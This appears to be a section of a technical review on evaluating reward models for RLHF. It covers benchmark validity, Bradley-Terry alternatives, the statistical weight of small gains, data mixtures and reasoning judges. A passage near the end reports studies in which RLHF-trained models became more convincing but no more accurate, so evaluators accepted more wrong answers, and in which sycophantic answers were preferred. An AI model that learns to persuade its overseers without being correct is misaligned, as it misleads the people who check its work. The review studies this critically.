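Malik and colleagues checked whether RewardBench 2 scores predict usefulness by having 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. The models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. This is strong evidence that the benchmark separates good reward models from bad ones, but weaker evidence about small differences, since a reward model that scored 60.0 did almost as well at picking answers as one that scored 67.9 (53.6 against 53.8). The researchers chose a fairly weak language model to write the answers because stronger ones got too many right for selection to make much difference.

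The benchmark score was a poor guide to how well a reward model worked in training. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
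| Nine ordinary ones from the Tulu family | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three trained on reversed labels | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Two trained only on the Skywork dataset | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

Very bad reward models made the language model worse or improved it little. Among the nine ordinary ones, a higher benchmark score did not lead to a better language model, and the best language model was trained with a reward model that scored 55.6. Reporting the best result over several settings may have hidden some differences. The Llama-based reward models were the best at selection but barely improved the language model in training. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should share its origins with the language model it trains and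 be trained on prompts similar to those used in PPO.

The original RewardBench had a similar problem. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were correlated with worse results after RLHF. A gain of one or two benchmark points is therefore weak evidence of how good the trained model will be.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

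Razin and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identify one reason accuracy isn't enough. Training also depends on how widely the scores vary among the answers that the language model currently writes. At each step, reinforcement learning changes the log odds of an answer in proportion to

probability of the answer × (its score − average score).

Suppose a language model writes A, B and C equally often, and their true scores are 2, 1 and 0. A reward model that scores them 0.02, 0.01 and 0 orders every pair correctly, but the scores are so close together that training barely changes the language model. Another reward model scores them 2, 0 and 1, which puts B and C in the wrong order. At the start of training, using this less accurate reward model raises the average true score 50 times as fast, because it scores A much higher than B and C.

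Multiplying all the scores by 100 would fix this example but, like tuning λ, it can't correct a spread that varies between prompts.

A benchmark can easily miss the problem if it pairs A with a terrible answer that the language model never writes. The reward model can rank that pair correctly by a huge margin and still barely distinguish A from B. The same reward model can also work well for training one language model and badly for another, because the two write different answers. This could help explain the Llama results, though differences in score spread aren't the only possible cause.

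### The 12,000-run study

In the largest controlled comparison, Sun and colleagues tested Bradley-Terry against a simpler alternative, the ordinary classifier described earlier, which predicts whether an answer won without using the opposing answer. They used six language models, two datasets, three ways of choosing pairs, six noise levels, three kinds of reward model, four amounts of data and five random seeds. A full grid of these settings has 12,960 runs.

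To make so many runs feasible, they used small networks or sets of decision trees as reward models instead of training whole language models. Each reward model took a fixed numerical representation of the text as input. An existing reward model served as the annotator. Its labels were drawn by the logistic rule, with a rationality coefficient that made between 5% and 38% of them wrong. They then used each new reward model to pick the best of 500 answers and measured the improvement with the annotator's scores.

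The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry, though Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers lost less performance as the labels became noisier. At a moderate noise level, they kept their lead as the number of labels rose from 5,000 to 40,000.

This result is surprising because the simulated annotator followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the classifiers can't have done better by describing its choices more accurately. They probably did better because they were less sensitive to noise. Bradley-Terry gives a response more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. This helps when the labels are clean, but when many are wrong, the opponent's estimated score can add more error than information. With limited data, then, even the correct model of choice may not produce the best reward model.

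Two people comparing language-model answers often disagree more than 10% of the time, so the noisy settings are probably more realistic. But the simulated errors were random and the test scores came from the same source as the labels, so the study can't show how either method handles a bias that people share.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Sun and colleagues also tried showing the annotator answers to two different prompts, which both methods allow. Answers to different prompts usually differ more in quality, which makes the choice easier. If true scores within each prompt and the prompts' average scores both have a standard deviation of 1, and the rationality coefficient is 1, comparing across prompts raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 72.5%.

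Reward models trained on these comparisons selected better answers on both datasets. To find out why, the researchers generated ten answers per prompt and made two artificial datasets, one pairing the two middle-ranked answers and the other pairing the best with the worst. With the middle-ranked pairs, ordinary comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model, and comparing across prompts helped a great deal. It made little difference with the best and worst pairs. Randomly chosen pairs had score gaps close to those of the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that many ordinary datasets compare answers that are too similar.

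Comparing answers to different prompts may be much harder for people than for the simulated annotator, which had already given every answer a numerical score and could compare a recipe with a legal explanation by subtraction. A person would first have to decide what would make one better than the other. People might also choose the answer to the more interesting question, and a reward model could then learn to score the prompt rather than the answer.

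### The richer models side by side

The table gives the main comparison for each model described in earlier sections. A dash means the comparison didn't include that kind of test. Two gains separated by "and" are for preference models built from Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | Assumption it relaxes | Compared with | Same data? | Gain in prediction | Effect on the trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
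| Soft-TAC | Surprising labels deserve the most weight | Logistic loss | Yes | – | Laps 7 seconds faster; no significant gain in three other tasks |
| Cut points | Choices have no strength | Weighted loss | Yes | 1.7 points on RewardBench | – |
| Grade distribution | Noise has one shape for all answers | Bradley-Terry loss | Yes | 1.1 to 2.1 points | – |
| ResponseRank | Choices have no strength | Bradley-Terry | Adds agreement between annotators | 3.0 points on RewardBench 2 | – |
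| Plackett-Luce | Pairs from one ranking are separate | Split pairs | Yes | – | Worse in six of nine robot settings |
| Arrow model | Preferences have no cycles | Bradley-Terry | Yes | 1.2 and 0.7 points on RewardBench | 1.4 points fewer wins after length correction |
| Hybrid cyclic model | Preferences have no cycles | Bradley-Terry | Yes | 1.7 and 0.9 points on RewardBench 2 | 2.9 and 0.1 points more wins |
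| Score distribution, 1st percentile | Annotators share one standard | Single score | Yes | Prefers harmful answers 13.4% of the time, not 25.1%; loses 2 points on helpfulness | – |
| Group models | Annotators share one standard | One shared model | Yes | 0.5 points | Largest group loss 1.73, not 3.18 |
| Regret | People judge clips by reward collected | Sum of rewards | Yes | Loss of 0.57, not 0.62 | Better driving from 18 to 91 preferences |
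| Ratings and choices | One label is enough | Choices only | Adds ratings | 3.5 points on RewardBench | Measured by its own ratings |
| Critique rewards | The choice alone is enough | Rewards for choices | Adds human critiques | 1.8 points | Won 52%, lost 39% |

On identical data, most gains in accuracy are between 0.5 and 2 points. The two gains of 3 points or more came from methods that used extra information, such as ratings or the level of agreement. This suggests that collecting more informative labels helps more than changing the formula, though the tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

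The hybrid cyclic model has the most complete evidence that its gains carry over to the trained language model. With constant weights, Huang and colleagues used the same training method for the hybrid and Bradley-Terry, so only the preference model differed. After three rounds, the language models trained with the hybrid scored higher on all three public tests, for both starting models. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, they led by 2.7 and 0.9 percentage points. The gain was generally larger with the smaller preference model.

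### How much does a one-point gain mean?

Against the best alternative, the hybrid gained 1.23 points with Gemma-2B and 0.85 with Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench 2. Converting the Llama percentages back to numbers of questions shows where the gain came from:

| Subset | Questions | Bradley-Terry right | Hybrid right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 307 | 325 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | 55 | 56 |
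| Math | 183 | 118 | 110 |
| Safety | 450 | 417 | 418 |
| Focus | 495 | 450 | 469 |
| Ties | 102 | 75 | 76 |
| Total | 1,865 | 1,422 | 1,454 |

Almost all of the improvement is in factuality and focus, where questions have one right answer and no cycles. Each reported ties score corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 102, so these scores seem to measure only whether the right answers ranked highest and to omit the part of the official score that compares the gaps.

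For the average of the six subsets, the standard error is

(1/6) × √(sum over subsets of p(1 − p)/n),

where p is a subset's accuracy and n its number of questions. For either Llama model this is about 1.2 points. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be 1.7 points, twice the gain.

Both models answered the same questions, though, so a paired test is more precise. It ignores the questions that both got right or both got wrong. If exactly one model is right on 10% of the questions in each subset, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.9 points, and a gain of 0.85 points could still easily be due to chance. The evidence for the hybrid is stronger if every question counts equally. If exactly one model is again right on 10% of the questions, the hybrid might be the only one right on 110 and Bradley-Terry on 78. The difference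 is then 32/√188 = 2.3 standard errors, which would be significant on its own. If exactly one model is right on 20% of the questions, the difference falls to 1.7 standard errors.

This test needs each model's result on every question, which the subset averages don't provide. The test would also compare only the two trained models, whereas the claim is about two methods, and training the same method again can give a different score. Two of Malik and colleagues' reward models with the same listed starting model, data and settings scored 60.0 and 59.1, and another such pair scored 72.9 and 71.9. If the hybrid's scores vary as much, each method would need about five training runs for a gain of 0.85 to reach two standard errors.

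Tests of altered versions of the hybrid support this caution. Across two sizes, with and without each of three components, its Llama scores ranged from 69.98 to 71.25, and two of the altered versions beat both full models. The hybrid beat Bradley-Terry with both starting models, so a small real improvement is plausible, but these results don't establish one.

### Better data for the same formula

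Malik and colleagues trained all their own reward models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which makes it possible to see what other choices achieve. They used a Tulu dataset of 270,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o, a Skywork dataset of 80,000 comparisons selected from existing collections, or both. These are the best RewardBench 2 scores for each combination:

| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
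|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 8B DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 8B RL | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |

Training on both datasets scored 1.5 to 8.8 points higher than training on the better one alone. With Llama 8B Instruct the gain was 2.3 points, well above the hybrid's gain of 0.85 from the same starting model. With Llama, the Tulu data did better on factuality (75.4% against 62.5% for Skywork), and the Skywork data did better on focus (92.3% against 76.2% for Tulu). The starting model mattered even more. With both datasets, a reward model built from the base Llama 8B scored 64.9, nearly eight points below one built from the instruction-tuned version.

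These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose settings and seeds by their scores on the benchmark. The larger mixture also takes longer to train on, but the gains are too large for that alone to explain them.

The Skywork reward models are a stronger example. The original 8-billion-parameter Llama version scored 73.1, and the Skywork-Reward-V2 model of the same size scored 84.1. Even the 3-billion-parameter V2 model reached 74.7. The developers kept the Bradley-Terry loss but trained V2 on about 26 million comparisons that people and language models had filtered together. Other parts of the training recipe may also have changed, so we can't credit the whole 11-point gain to the data. But the Bradley-Terry formula wasn't what limited the earlier version, since V2 scored higher with the same loss.

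### A repair to the loss

Another possible source of improvement is the way training applies the Bradley-Terry loss. The network's last layer computes a score by multiplying the answer's numerical representation, h, by a set of weights. For one comparison, the change in those weights is proportional to

(1 − predicted probability of the observed choice) × (h(chosen) − h(rejected)).

The first factor is the prediction error. The second depends on how differently the network represents the two answers. Suppose the model gives two pairs a 50% chance each. One pair is an essay and a refusal, with representations 10 units apart. The other is two calculations that differ by one digit, with representations 1 unit apart. Training on the first pair changes the weights ten times as much and widens that pair's score gap 100 times as much. The model can therefore learn too little from pairs where a small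 change in wording makes an answer wrong.

The recent method NormBT rescales each pair's update to offset the effect of the distance between the two responses. It keeps the logistic model of choice, so any improvement would not be evidence that people choose by some other rule. It could also amplify noise, because it gives more weight to close pairs, and some of these are near-copies that annotators choose between at random.

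### Reward models that reason first

A language model can also write out its reasoning before it judges, which lets it recalculate a sum or check a date. An ordinary reward model has to do this in a single pass over the answer.

Malik and colleagues' results suggest that this helps most with math. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model of mid-2025, got 89.8% of the math questions right, and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 got 77.6%. But Skywork scored higher on focus, by 98.4% to 80.5%, and overall, by 84.1 to 79.5. Newer language models are probably better judges than these.

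The two models differ in size, training and purpose, so this isn't a like-for-like comparison. The researchers also tried two ways of prompting each language model and reported the better one. A fair test would start from one language model, train it on one set of comparisons with and without written reasoning, and give both versions the same amount of computation. The critique experiment described earlier uses the same starting model for both versions, but both reason before choosing, so its gain of 1.8 points shows the value of rewarding good reasons, not of reasoning itself.

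Evaluations of such judges can also omit the questions where a richer output might matter most. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tests language models that judge using written evaluation guidance, leaves out the ties subset because its judges have to choose one best answer. It also sets aside 100 questions from each of the other subsets to develop the guidance. This leaves only 60 questions on precise instructions, so each one changes that subset's score by 1.7 percentage points.

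### Do annotators reward quality?

A more accurate model of people's choices is a better judge of quality only to the extent that people choose the better answer. Several studies show that they don't always do so. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred convincing answers that agreed with a user's mistaken belief over correct ones. The same year Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo reported that an assertive tone made annotators notice fewer factual errors. Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the measured improvement from RLHF.

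Training can make these weaknesses worse. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models with RLHF on reading questions and programming tasks, then asked people with limited time to check the answers. The trained models were more convincing but no more accurate. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by about 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming tasks.

A richer model helps here only if it separates the bias from the rest of the judgement, and accuracy on held-out choices can't show whether it does.

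Disagreement also limits how well any model can predict choices without knowing who is choosing. Suppose two randomly chosen annotators agree on 70% of pairs. This could happen because every pair splits people about 82 to 18, in which case a perfect model could match about 82% of new labels. It could also happen because people are unanimous on 40% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, in which case even a perfect model could match only 70%. A reward model with 75% accuracy would be about seven points below the limit in the first case and could reach that score only by luck in the second. Researchers therefore need repeated labels for the same pairs to know whether a richer model could do better.

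### Language models as judges of the result

Huang and colleagues, like many others, used language models to grade their trained systems. To check the grades, one person judged 500 of the pairs that GPT-4o-mini had judged. The person and the model agreed on 442, or 88.4%, when chance alone would give about 51%. The agreement is good, but GPT-4o-mini chose one side in 55.8% of the pairs, while the person chose it in 54.6%. That difference of 1.2 points is as large as some of the gains under discussion. Some of this difference would cancel out when the same model grades both systems, as long as its errors don't favour one of them.

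They also repeated one comparison with three GPT models as judges. The hybrid with changing weights beat Bradley-Terry under all three, by 1.3, 0.9 and 3.1 points, so a quirk of one judge is unlikely to explain the result. But the three judges come from one company and may favor the same kinds of answers. They also graded the same trained systems, so the repetition doesn't show that a new training run would give the same result.

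Reward models also have preferences of this kind. When Malik and colleagues had their reward models score answers from eight language models to 977 prompts, each group of reward models ranked answers from its own family slightly higher than other groups did. A developer who uses related models to write, score and grade answers could conclude that the answers are good when they score well because the models are related.

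### What accuracy leaves out

Defenders of richer models can fairly object that the usual tests hardly measure what these models are designed to do. RewardBench 2 needs clear right answers, so it leaves out some categories of safety question on which people disagree about what a model should do. A model of disagreement has little chance to show an advantage on questions chosen because people agree on the answers.

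Accuracy also doesn't measure calibration. Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B. A model that gives A a 55% chance and one that gives it a 95% chance both pick A, so both have 55% accuracy. But their average log losses are 0.69 and 1.38. The second model would also push a language model much harder towards A, which would leave the 45% who prefer B worse off.

The case for special models of ties is weaker, at least on this benchmark. Plain Bradley-Terry reward models scored 87.6% on the ties subset when built from Qwen 7B Instruct and 88.3% when built from Llama 70B Instruct. A good starting model and varied data were enough for them to give equally valid answers similar scores, without any tie labels. But the questions in this subset have short, obvious answers, and the result may not extend to two long essays that are equally good in different ways.

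Average accuracy can completely hide a safety benefit. The cautious score distribution could rank lower on a leaderboard based on average accuracy because it loses points on helpfulness, but a developer worried about rare, serious failures might accept that loss.

Minority views need a different test, with accuracy reported separately for each group. If a personal model raised accuracy for a 10% minority from 45% to 70% and left accuracy for everyone else unchanged, overall accuracy would rise by only 2.5 points. On a benchmark with one right answer per question, it might not rise at all.
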